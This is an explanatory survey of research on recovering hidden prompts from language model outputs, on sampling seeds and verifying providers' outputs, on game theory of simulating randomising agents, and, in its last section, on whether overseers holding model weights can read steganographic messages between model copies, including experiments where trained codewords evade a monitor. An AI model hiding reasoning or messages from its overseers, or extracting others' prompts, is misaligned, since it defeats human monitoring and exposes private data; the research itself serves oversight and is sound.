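Skapars and colleagues ran most of their tests on TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. In one test, each prompt was one to three tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary, and each search had 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of prompts that SODA recovered exactly. The columns show how many output tokens the investigator had, and the rows show how many logits they had for each one.

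| Logits for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Highest 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Highest 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Highest 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

A single full set of logits was almost always enough to recover the prompt, and the highest 100 logits, about 0.2% of the set, were nearly as good. Recovery succeeded less often with a hundred tokens of text than with the highest ten logits for one token. In the bottom row, the success rate falls as the output gets longer, although a longer output can't contain less information about the prompt. The extra failures must come from the search, apparently because it is harder to match many outputs at once within 1,000 steps.

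Longer prompts are much harder to recover. The next table is for random prompts and one full set of logits, with up to 100,000 steps for each search.

| Prompt length in tokens | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 92.2% | 42.4% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 32.9% | 2.9% |
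| 9 | 34.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The number of parameters only partly explains the differences between models. SODA did better on this version of GPT-2 than on a Qwen model a third of its size. The Qwen models have a vocabulary about three times as large, so the search has more tokens to choose from at every position.

Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. For prompts of up to ten tokens on TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 79.5% of the random ones, 87.6% of openings from Reddit comments, and 95.7% of extracts from stories of the kind the model had learned to write. With a hundred starting points, it recovered some story extracts as long as 17 tokens. On synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal details, it recovered no prompt exactly, though it placed 139 tokens of personal information correctly, less than 1% of the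 total.

When SODA had full logits, every prompt it accepted was the right one. It found no match when Skapars and colleagues gave it the wrong prompt length. A match is therefore strong evidence, which could help a company find out whether its model produced some harmful output. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the prompt may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it.

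### Why text tells so much less than logits

Suppose the model that answers with a direction gives "left" a logit of 4 and "right" a logit of 1 after the prompt "red card". After "scarlet card" it might give them 3.8 and 1.1. Someone who sees the logits can tell the two prompts apart, but the most likely answer to both is "left".

The full set of logits keeps nearly everything in the final state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The model multiplies the state by a fixed table to get its logits, so the 50,257 logits of TinyStories-33M are all combinations of the same 768 numbers. Anyone who knows the probabilities of slightly more than 768 suitable tokens can usually reverse the multiplication. The injectivity theorem for the final state therefore also applies to the full set of logits, at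 least for a model whose table loses no information. This explains why one full set was enough in SODA's tests.

In contrast, a single output token has only 50,257 possible values. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ three-token prompts, so on average about 2.5 billion of them lead to each possible output. A random three-token prompt has 46.9 bits of entropy, and one output token can reveal at most 15.6 of them. Consistent with this, when SODA had one token of text, 98.2% of the prompts it accepted were wrong. These prompts produced the observed token, but so did many others, including the original.

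With a hundred output tokens, SODA accepted no wrong prompts, but it failed to find most of the right ones. The text probably did determine the prompt in most of these cases, though a search that misses most of the right prompts could also miss some wrong ones that fit the text. If so, an investigator with a hundred tokens is limited mainly by the difficulty of the computation, rather than by missing information as with one token.

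Text also makes the search harder. With full logits, SODA can measure how far a guess's output is from the true output on 50,257 numbers and detect whether a small change to the guess helps. With text, it can measure only how close each observed token is to being the model's highest-scoring token. Once a guess gives that token the highest score, the token can't help improve the guess further, even if the guess is still far from the original prompt.

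All these text-only figures are for a model that always picks its most likely token. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so even the right prompt may not reproduce the text.

### Inverters that learn from examples

SODA starts every search from scratch and uses no information about what people usually write. Another approach is to train a second model, an inverter, to guess prompts from outputs, using many pairs of the two. Morris, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Language Model Inversion* (2023), using the probabilities for a single next token as the output. Nazir and colleagues report that the best version exactly recovered 23% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that resembled its training prompts.

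Nazir and colleagues' own inverter, PILS, uses the probabilities for a series of output tokens, which it compresses with the shortcut described above. It recovered 51% of the same kind of prompts, those that resembled its training data, but 24% when it had the probabilities for only one token. Later tokens help because a reply often repeats or paraphrases part of the prompt, sometimes only well after the reply begins. On requests for computer code from a separate collection, PILS recovered 60% of the prompts, compared with 17% for an earlier inverter that used only text. On a collection of general conversations, it recovered 13%.

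PILS works without the target model's weights if a service will run the hidden prompt repeatedly, report the probability of the most likely token, and let users add a bonus to any token's logit. The investigator looks for the smallest bonus that makes a given token the most likely one. The size of that bonus shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one, and therefore the token's original probability. A service can block this by not letting users add bonuses. Training the inverter also takes a great many queries. Nazir and colleagues used about two million prompts.

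Sometimes it is easier to ask the model to repeat its prompt. The version of Llama 2 without chat training tends to repeat its context, and the best of several such requests recovered 61.5% of the code prompts, compared with 48% for PILS.

An investigator who has only text can still train an inverter. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an inverter that includes the target model, so it requires the target's weights. A small trained network converts the reply into lists of numbers of the kind the target model takes as input. The target model, with its weights unchanged, then generates a guess at the prompt. Having the weights helped, but the method still exactly recovered only 10.43% of users' prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, averaged over eight collections. An earlier text-based inverter that didn't use the target's weights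 recovered 3.99%, and GPT-4o, given only four examples of replies with their prompts, recovered 4.28%.

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only queries to the target model and the text it returns. The method has the target model write a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary, reverses the order of the tokens, and trains a new model on the reversed passages to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on 400 real prompts, the new model can start from the end of a reply and write backwards until it has written a prompt. Recovering the exact tokens also requires the target model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

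The main test used a small Qwen chat model's replies to 100 prompts. Suhail and colleagues report an "exact match" score of 64.77. This looks like the average share of tokens that matched, which is an easier standard than the one in the other studies. It probably isn't the percentage of prompts that the inverter recovered in full, because that would be a whole number for 100 prompts.

Inverters rely heavily on a prior learned from their training prompts. Skapars and colleagues trained one on stories to recover prompts from 25 tokens of TinyStories-33M's output. It recovered 29.4% of new story prompts, 9.9% of Reddit prompts and 0.2% of random ones. An inverter's success on ordinary prompts therefore depends a lot on how predictable those prompts are.

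### Recovering the gist

Text-based inverters do much better when an approximate answer is enough. The method of Ye and colleagues exactly recovered only 0.40% of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, even with replies to eight questions for each prompt. Yet GPT-4o gave its guesses an average score of 94.2 out of 100. The guesses also scored 92.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning that compares two texts as lists of numbers.

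Such similarity scores make recovery look better than it is. In a test by Skapars and colleagues, one older method scored 61.5 on the same measure without putting a single token in the right place. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out of their results because nearly everything scores highly on it.

In an example from Suhail and colleagues, a user asked how to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies, and the inverter produced seven possible prompts from the reply. One was exactly right, but another asked about the competitors' strengths and weaknesses, and another asked for a list of pricing strategies. All of them are about competitors and prices, but an investigator with only the reply wouldn't know which one the user had typed.

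When Suhail and colleagues gave the recovered prompts back to the Qwen model, its new replies were usually close in meaning to the originals, so the gist of a prompt may be enough to predict how the model would answer the same question. The gist is less useful when one detail decides what the model does. If a shop instructs its model to approve refunds up to $50, someone who recovers "be careful with refunds" can't predict what the model will do with a request for $60.

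### What "invertible" means

Nikolaou and colleagues call language models invertible in the sense that no two prompts produce the same final state. SipIt can recover the prompt in practice if the states at every position are available. For SODA, inverting a model means finding the prompt within a limited number of steps. It does this reliably for prompts of a few tokens and hardly ever for long ones. For a learned inverter, it means guessing the prompt correctly often enough, on prompts like those in its training data.

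The theorem doesn't extend to ordinary replies because a reply leaves out most of the information in the model's states. The prompts "3-1" and "1+1" produce different states but, as Ye and colleagues point out, both can get the answer "2".

Longer replies can reveal much more, but even these are often far shorter than the context. If a sub-agent condenses 20,000 tokens of search results into a 2,000-token summary, a great many possible sets of results must lead to the same summary. A lead agent with the same weights can't tell from the summary which set the sub-agent read, however good its inverter is.

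The weights are more useful for checking a short list of suspected prompts. The investigator can run the model on each prompt and multiply together the probabilities it assigns to the observed reply's tokens, which gives the probability of the whole reply. Suppose this probability is 10⁻³⁰ for prompt A and 10⁻³² for prompt B. The reply is then 100 times as likely under A as under B. But if people send B a thousand times as often as A, B is ten times as likely to have produced the reply.

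## Random sampling as a hidden input

Someone who has a language model's weights and a stranger's full prompt can calculate the probability of any reply, but usually can't predict which reply the model will write because they don't know r, the random draw. An ordinary computer produces this draw with another calculation, so someone with the right information can predict it exactly.

### How a program draws a token

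In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain the process using the example of a customer support agent choosing its next step. For simplicity, each step is a single token, and the agent has only four to choose from.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 63.7% | 0 to 0.637 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 20.2% | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 14.2% | 0.839 to 0.981 |
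| Deny the request | −1.0 | 1.9% | 0.981 to 1 |

1. The model calculates a logit for each token from the context.
2. The program divides the logits by a setting called the temperature and converts them into probabilities. The table uses a temperature of 1. At 0.5, looking up the order would have a probability of 86.9%, and at 2 it would have 45.3%.
3. The program gives each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the token's probability.
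4. A pseudorandom generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.7 means that the agent escalates the case.

The generator is a fixed calculation that keeps a number, called its state, in memory. The seed is its starting state. Suppose a toy generator multiplies its state by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16 as its new state. It then divides the new state by 16 to get the draw. With a seed of 7, the first new state is 6 (the remainder of 38), so the first draw is 0.375. The next three draws are 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. Real generators have much larger states but work on the same principle.

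Suppose four customers in a row send the agent the same request, and each request uses one draw. The agent looks up the order for the first three customers and escalates the case for the fourth. The weights, context and seed were the same each time, but each draw changed the generator's state. Predicting a reply therefore also requires the generator's current state, or the seed and the number of draws since the start. If all users share one generator, the number of draws depends on what everyone else has asked. Some programs avoid this by giving each request its own seed.

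### With and without the seed

Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, context, sampling method and random number generator state, and their arithmetic is identical. They calculate the same probabilities and make the same draw, so they pick the same token. Each copy adds this token to its context, and its generator moves to the same next state, so every later token matches too. Hydari and Iqbal provide a short program that loads two copies of GPT-2, gives their generators the same seed, and checks that they write the same 40 tokens.

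Someone who knows everything except the generator's state has only the probabilities in the table. They are missing about 1.39 bits of information about this one token. Running a copy with made-up seeds doesn't help, just as made-up inputs didn't help with Ben's lock.

One token can greatly change what an agent does. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, an agent writing a database query might select only customers whose status is "active", or it might also include those whose status is "pending". The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different data, which then enters the agent's context and affects everything it does next.

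The uncertainty about a long reply can be smaller than the token probabilities imply. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a program that uses a new seed for each reply can give at most 4.3 billion different replies to a given context. If each token carried 0.88 bits of entropy, a 1,000-token reply would have 880 bits with truly random draws, but at most 32 bits with a 32-bit seed.

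### Differences in arithmetic

Two machines can also calculate slightly different logits from the same weights and context. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

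Different chips and software add numbers in different orders. The order can vary even on one machine, because servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the machine does its sums. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the program always took the most likely token and so made no random draws. The other users' requests can differ between two copies of the model, so they are another input that a predictor may not have.

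A small change in the logits matters only if it changes which token is sampled. Suppose the first interval in the table ends at 0.6370 on one machine and at 0.6371 on another. This difference changes the token only if the draw falls between the two numbers, which happens once in 10,000 draws. Once the tokens differ, the machines have different contexts, and the rest of their texts may have little in common.

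In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that removes these differences by fixing the type of chip, the software versions and the order of additions, and recording the seed. They ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips, for 10,000 runs in total. After each run they computed a single hash of the prompt, logits and tokens, and all the hashes matched. During testing they had found some mismatches caused by faulty memory, so they turned on error correction. Their matrix multiplication routines ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of the standard ones.

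None of the hashes from H100 chips matched those from the older A100. The logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷, but a hash changes completely if any logit differs at all. Differences that small would rarely change a token. For an exact prediction, f has to include the chip and the order of its additions, but someone who has the seed can still predict most tokens without these details.

### Working back from the text to the seed

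Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" a probability of 0.3. The sampler draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs "left" if it is below 0.7. Someone who sees "left" learns that the draw was below 0.7, but not where in that range it fell. This narrows the possible range to 70% of its original length, which provides log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, of information about the draw. Seeing "right" would narrow the range to 30% and provide 1.74 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each output, is 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the token.

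If each token reveals 0.88 bits on average, it takes at least about 37 tokens to single out a 32-bit seed (32 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 36.4). A wrong seed could easily still fit the text at that point, but after 50 typical tokens the chance that any does is about 1 in 4,000.

The search takes little compute. The investigator runs the model once over the observed text to get the probabilities at each position, which don't depend on the seed. Testing a seed then requires only generating its draws and checking them against the text, and most wrong seeds fail within a few tokens. At 100 million seeds a second, trying every seed would take about 43 seconds.

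All this assumes that the investigator knows the context, the type of generator, the sampling method and the number of earlier draws. Predictable text reveals less about the seed. If the more likely token has a probability of 95% each time, a token reveals only 0.29 bits on average, and the investigator needs at least 112 tokens. If the program always takes the most likely token, the text reveals nothing about the seed.

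An investigator who finds the seed can predict every later draw from the same generator. The seed is like Ada's unknown program in that it has to be learned only once. If the program instead draws from a physical source, such as electrical noise, there is no seed to find, and the investigator is in Ben's position, missing new information at every token.

A cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed falls between these cases. About 291 tokens would contain enough information to determine the seed, but searching through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities would take more computation than any investigator could perform.

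### What would the model have written with another prompt?

Someone who has the seed can answer this question by running the model on the new prompt with the same draws. Otherwise, they have to infer what the draws might have been from the text the model actually wrote. The answer depends on how the program uses its random numbers.

Many programs that run language models, including the widely used vLLM, don't look up a single draw in a list of intervals. They use the Gumbel-max method, which makes a separate draw for every token in the vocabulary. The program takes a random number u between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(−ln u), and adds the result to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. (At temperatures other than 1, it first multiplies the random part by the temperature.)

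Suppose "left" has a logit of 4 and "right" a logit of 1. If the random parts are −0.5 for "left" and 2 for "right", the totals are 3.5 and 3, and the program picks "left". If the random part for "right" had been 3, its total would have been 4, and the program would have picked "right". Over many draws, the program picks "left" about 95% of the time, which is the probability the logits give it. The method is equivalent to Li and El Gamal's construction with exponential random numbers.

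Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use this method to infer the random parts in hindsight. For each token of an observed text, their algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a total for the token that the model wrote. The highest total follows a known distribution, which depends only on the logits.
2. It draws a total for every other token, on condition that the total is below the first one.
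3. It subtracts each token's logit from its total. This leaves a set of random parts that would have produced the observed token.
4. It adds these random parts to the new logits and picks the token with the highest total.

The observed text doesn't fully determine the random parts, so each run of the algorithm gives one possible answer. Repeated runs show how likely each answer is.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt the same. The same steps apply when the prompt changes, because it also affects the choice of token only through the logits. In one experiment, they edited a version of GPT-2 so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, inferred the random parts, and generated the sentences again with the edited model. Of the new sentences, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and the rest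 placed it in Paris.

Other details changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder from "Bernard le Gendre" to "Pope Hadrian". If the two models had used fresh random draws, their sentences would probably have differed even without the edit. Reusing the same draws lets researchers attribute the changes to the edit.

The main objection is that different sampling methods can give different answers. Suppose the original prompt gives "left" a probability of 0.4, "right" 0.4 and "stop" 0.2, and the model writes "right". The new prompt gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. How likely the model is to have still written "right" under the new prompt depends on the sampling method.

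- If the program uses intervals in the order left, right, stop, the interval for "right" moves from 0.4–0.8 to 0.2–0.6. The draw could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, so the answer is 50%.
- If the program uses intervals but puts "right" first, its interval is 0–0.4 for both prompts, and the answer is 100%.
- If the program uses the Gumbel-max method, the answer is 5/6, or about 83%.

All three programs give the same probabilities for each prompt on its own, so, as Ravfogel and colleagues accept, no number of separate outputs could show which program was running. They chose the Gumbel-max method partly because it is simple and partly because researchers have long used similar models of human choice. It also has the advantage that a new prompt can switch the model's choice to another token only if it raises that token's odds relative to the original choice. Interval methods don't guarantee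 this.

The objection is much weaker for a language model whose code is available. The sampling method is part of the model's decision procedure, and anyone with the code can read it, whereas nobody can look up how a person's brain turns chance into choices. Someone who has only the model's weights still has to guess the sampling method.

### Checking a provider's output with a shared seed

A company that runs a model for customers could save money by using a cheaper version, such as one with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the replies would still look normal. Karvonen and colleagues designed a test for this called Token-DiFR, which works because knowing the random seed nearly determines what the original model would write.

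The company and the checker first agree on a seed. The checker then runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the company's reply together. This is faster than generating the reply, because the copy can process all the tokens in parallel. At each position, the checker adds the random noise generated from the seed to the logits and finds the token with the highest total. The score is the gap between this total and the total for the token the company reported.

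If the tokens match, the score is zero. Suppose they differ, and the totals are 3.50 for the checker's token and 3.49 for the company's. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. A gap of 2 would probably mean the company used different weights, a different seed or different settings. The checker caps the largest gaps so that a few extreme ones don't dominate, and averages the scores over many tokens.

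Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. When both sides ran the model properly, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. They measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and allowed at most 1% false alarms. The method detected 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For the two smaller models, it took 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed reliably, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler change, in which some of the model's intermediate results were stored at lower precision. Such small changes need many tokens because often more than 95% of the tokens still match.

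A checker without the seed can measure how probable the company's tokens are on average. Detecting some problems, such as rounded weights, then takes about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as it would with the seed. This test is also easy to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a model with rounded weights until the average came out right, the test did hardly better than guessing. Token-DiFR still worked well, because very few of the many texts with the right average probability contain the tokens that a particular seed requires.

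The method works less well when differences between machines are as large as the change it is meant to detect. With the 30-billion-parameter model on mixed hardware, the standard version couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0. It could do so when both sides used the same set-up and the checker had a few thousand tokens.

The checker also needs the model's weights, the prompt and the company's sampling method, and the company must let customers choose the seed. If it won't, customers can ask for replies at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token and needs no seed. But a dishonest company could run the proper model for those requests and the cheaper one for all others.

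Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed hidden states instead of tokens. It needs no shared seed and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. However, it shows only that the right model processed the text, so a company could pass with a reply that the model's sampling procedure never produced.

### Simulating an agent that acts at random

Randomness also affects whether simulation can help people trust an agent. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action the agent will draw, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. If the agent uses a pseudorandom generator, pure-strategy simulation requires knowing the generator's state.

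Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and the robot picks each move with probability ⅓. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that the three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the move itself, so she always wins. If Bob instead chooses at random among three robots that each play only one move, Alice learns the move from either kind of simulation, because Bob made the random choice before sending the robot and its result is in the code she can examine.

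The main example is a trust game in which Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot or walk away. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob make $20,000 each, and if it defects, it keeps her money. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

| Alice's choice | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does best to send a robot that defects, so Alice walks away and both get nothing.

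Now suppose Alice can pay 2 for pure-strategy simulation and then trust the robot only if it is going to cooperate. She can't do this every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always send a cooperative robot and she could save the fee by trusting it without checking. In the equilibrium that helps both players, Bob's robot defects 2% of the time, so trusting it blindly loses Alice an average of 2 to theft, the same as the simulation fee. She simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly otherwise, so a defecting robot gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, the same as a cooperative one. On average, Alice makes 17.6 and Bob makes 20.

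In their earlier paper, Kovařík and colleagues found that lowering the simulation fee doesn't generally lead people to simulate more often. If the fee in this game fell from 2 to 1, Alice would still simulate 80% of the time, because that rate depends only on Bob's payoffs. Bob's robot would defect 1% of the time instead of 2%.

### Why knowing the probabilities doesn't help Alice

Suppose Alice can buy only mixed-strategy simulation, and Bob sends a robot that cooperates with probability q. If she trusts it, she expects to gain

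20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100

This is at least zero when q is at least 100/120, or 83.3%. To also recover the fee of 2, she needs q to be at least 102/120, or 85%.

Alice will regret paying for the simulation if the robot cooperates less than 85% of the time. But she can't get the fee back, so she will still trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time. (Kovařík and colleagues assume that when two choices are equally good for Alice, she takes the one Bob prefers.) At 83.3%, Bob makes about 33 if she trusts the robot, compared with 20 if it always cooperates. He also makes more from this robot than from a more cooperative one if she trusts the robot without simulating. He therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time.

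Alice then gains nothing from simulating. If the robot cooperates 83.3% of the time, trusting it is worth zero to her on average, and if it cooperates less, she walks away. Either way she would lose the fee, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then does best with a robot that always defects, and Alice walks away, just as she would if simulation were impossible.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation can't improve the outcome for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting, given a mild condition on how the simulated player may respond. The trust game is one of these games, because the robot acts only after Alice has handed over the money.

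If Bob could send only robots that make no random draws, or had to give Alice the generator's state along with the robot, the two kinds of simulation would reveal the same thing and the cooperative equilibrium would return. Being able to use hidden randomness therefore leaves him 20 worse off here.

### Partial trust

Mixed-strategy simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a safer way to trust the robot. Suppose she can trust it partially by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks. If she does this and the robot cooperates, she and Bob make 10 each. If it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partially.

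Partial trust is worth 10q − 25(1 − q) = 35q − 25 to Alice. She prefers full trust when 120q − 100 is at least 35q − 25, or when q is at least 75/85 (88.2%). If Bob's robot cooperates less often than this, she will choose partial trust after running a simulation, and Bob's profit will drop from about 29 to about 12, so he has a reason not to go below 88.2%. At that rate, full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the fee.

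In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time, and when she does, she fully trusts the first robot and walks away from the second. Otherwise, she chooses partial trust without simulating, and her expected loss from the defecting robot is 0.08 × 25 = 2, the same as the fee. On average, Alice gets about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Both do better than if she walked away, but worse than with pure-strategy simulation in the original game.

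The example assumes that Alice learns the exact probabilities. If she could only run a copy of the robot with fresh random draws, each run would show her a single action, and she would need a few hundred runs to distinguish a robot that cooperates 88% of the time from one that cooperates 83%. Kovařík and colleagues leave this kind of simulation for future work. They also prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation helps is NP-hard for games in general, so no simple rule is likely to cover every case.

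### When it is better to know less

Pure-strategy simulation can be harmful because it reveals every random choice an agent makes, including those unrelated to its trustworthiness. Suppose that after a successful deal, Bob's robot puts his profit of 20 into an account protected by one of three passwords, chosen at random. If Alice guesses the password, she gains 21 (the 20, plus 1 for the satisfaction). If she guesses wrong, she loses 42.

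When the robot picks a password at random, the expected value of a guess to Alice is ⅓ × 21 − ⅔ × 42 = −21, so she doesn't try. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't change this, because she learns only that the three passwords are equally likely. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the password itself, and if that simulation is cheap, Bob can expect her to steal his profit, so he refuses to deal with her.

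Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation, the weaker kind, is sometimes better than pure-strategy simulation. They add passwords and a right to refuse to the game with partial trust. In the resulting game, mixed-strategy simulation allows an equilibrium that both players prefer to any equilibrium without simulation, but pure-strategy simulation does not. If an AI agent uses a pseudorandom generator, an owner who reveals the seed to show that the agent will cooperate could also reveal every password and key the agent generates from that seed.

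## Whether holding the weights lets an overseer read hidden messages between copies

Suppose a company runs two copies of one language model, which send each other text as they work. An overseer, the person or system responsible for checking what the copies do, has the weights and reads every message. Whether the copies can still send each other something the overseer can't read depends on what the receiving copy uses besides the weights and the text.

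### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read everything in them. The prisoners must therefore hide their plan in letters that look ordinary, a technique called steganography. The warden wants to detect any hidden message and read it, but he may detect one without being able to read it.

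Christian Cachin's definition of security, from 1998, concerns whether the warden can notice anything. It compares C, the probability distribution of innocent letters, with S, the distribution of letters that carry a hidden message. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states it, a scheme is ε-secure if the relative entropy between the two is below ε:

D(C‖S) = sum over all letters x of C(x) × log₂(C(x) / S(x)) < ε

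Relative entropy is the evidence, in bits, that an innocent letter gives on average that it is innocent. Suppose a prisoner ends half of his innocent letters with "Love" and half with "Yours", but ends 60% of the letters that hide a message with "Love" and the rest with "Yours". If nothing else differs, the relative entropy is about 0.03 bits, and the warden would need about 340 innocent letters to shift the odds by a factor of 1,000. If the two distributions are identical, the relative entropy is zero, and neither more letters nor more computing would help him.

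*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that under perfect security of this kind, the prisoners can't hide more information than the entropy of the innocent source. A language model's choice between two equally likely tokens could therefore hide at most 1 bit. If the program always takes the most likely token, an overseer who knows the context knows what the innocent text would be, and any hidden message would have to change that text.

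The definition assumes that the warden knows what innocent letters look like. An overseer with a model's weights can calculate the probability of any text, but only if they also have its context. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out another difficulty in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. To collect samples of the innocent reasoning a model writes before it answers, someone would first have to separate it from reasoning with hidden content, which is the original problem.

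### What the overseer can decode

If the receiving copy uses only the weights, the visible text and a prompt that the overseer also has, the overseer can run another copy on the same text and prompt. That copy will compute the same hidden states and the same next-token probabilities, so the overseer can get whatever information the receiver gets. This overseer has every input the receiver has, unlike Ben, who couldn't use simulation to learn the number on a badge he hadn't seen.

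Suppose both copies have a note in their contexts that gives certain ordinary phrases a second meaning. The overseer's copy doesn't have the note, so it takes the phrases in their ordinary sense. As in Kerckhoffs's principle, the procedure is known and the secret is an input. The overseer can still use the weights to test guesses about the note, but this is practical only if there aren't too many plausible notes.

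If each copy has private randomness, the copies may in principle be able to exchange hidden messages that an overseer with limited computing power can't read, even if they agreed on no secret in advance. *Public key steganography* proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

An overseer who also records the contexts and seeds can recover such secrets by rerunning the copies with the same arithmetic. The record must include any notes and files the copies loaded, and it must begin before they created the secret. If the random draws came from a physical source instead of a seed, the overseer needs a record of the draws themselves.

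| What the receiver uses besides the weights and text | What the overseer has besides the weights and text | What the overseer can decode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing private | The receiver's prompt | Whatever the receiver can |
| A secret in both copies' contexts | Nothing | Only what the text conveys without the secret, unless they can guess it |
| A secret in both copies' contexts | Both contexts | Whatever the receiver can |
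| A secret made with private randomness | Contexts but no seeds | Possibly none of the hidden content, if computing power is limited |
| A secret made with private randomness | Complete contexts and seeds | Whatever the receiver can |

### How much a monitor misses

Anwar and colleagues measure hidden content by its usefulness. They give the same text to a receiver, which may know how to decode it, and to a trusted model that they call the sentinel. For each, they measure how much the text improves its performance on a chosen task. They then calculate

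gap = 1 − (sentinel's improvement / receiver's improvement)

If the gap is 0, the text helps the sentinel as much as the receiver. If it is 1, the text doesn't help the sentinel at all.

In one experiment, models had to track a coin through a series of flips. The researchers trained one model to use codewords for heads and tails in its written reasoning, which improved its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had never learned the codewords improved by only about 4 points, a gap of 0.92. The gap was 0.29 for a sentinel that had learned a smaller set of codewords. When the receiver and the sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero, as the first row of the table implies.

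In this experiment, training put the codewords in the receiver's weights, so an overseer needs the weights of the copy that is running. An overseer who has only the weights from before that copy's latest training could miss nearly everything.

As Anwar and colleagues gave a sentinel without the codewords more tokens for reasoning, it worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank. They nearly eliminated the gap by training a model to paraphrase the text so that the sentinel could use it, with a penalty if the paraphrase changed the receiver's answer.

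In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and tested whether other models could find a secret in it. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 received more training in the cipher. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Starting from the same weights as the receiver may have helped the GPT-4.1 sentinels, though the researchers suggest that stricter guardrails in the newer models could also explain the difference.

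The gap also depends on the task. One cipher changed words but left numbers alone, so the sentinel could use the text to answer maths questions about as well as the receiver, but it often missed remarks the researchers had inserted about being in an evaluation. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a text is harmless in other respects. The test would also miss a message that affected the receiver's behaviour only later.

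Anwar and colleagues created the hidden content themselves in these experiments, so their results show what a monitor can detect under known conditions, but not how often models hide messages in ordinary use.

### Obtaining a message without understanding it

An overseer's copy of the model may react to a hidden message exactly as the receiver does without the overseer knowing what the message is. The copy's hidden states aren't in words, and the visible text may look innocent.

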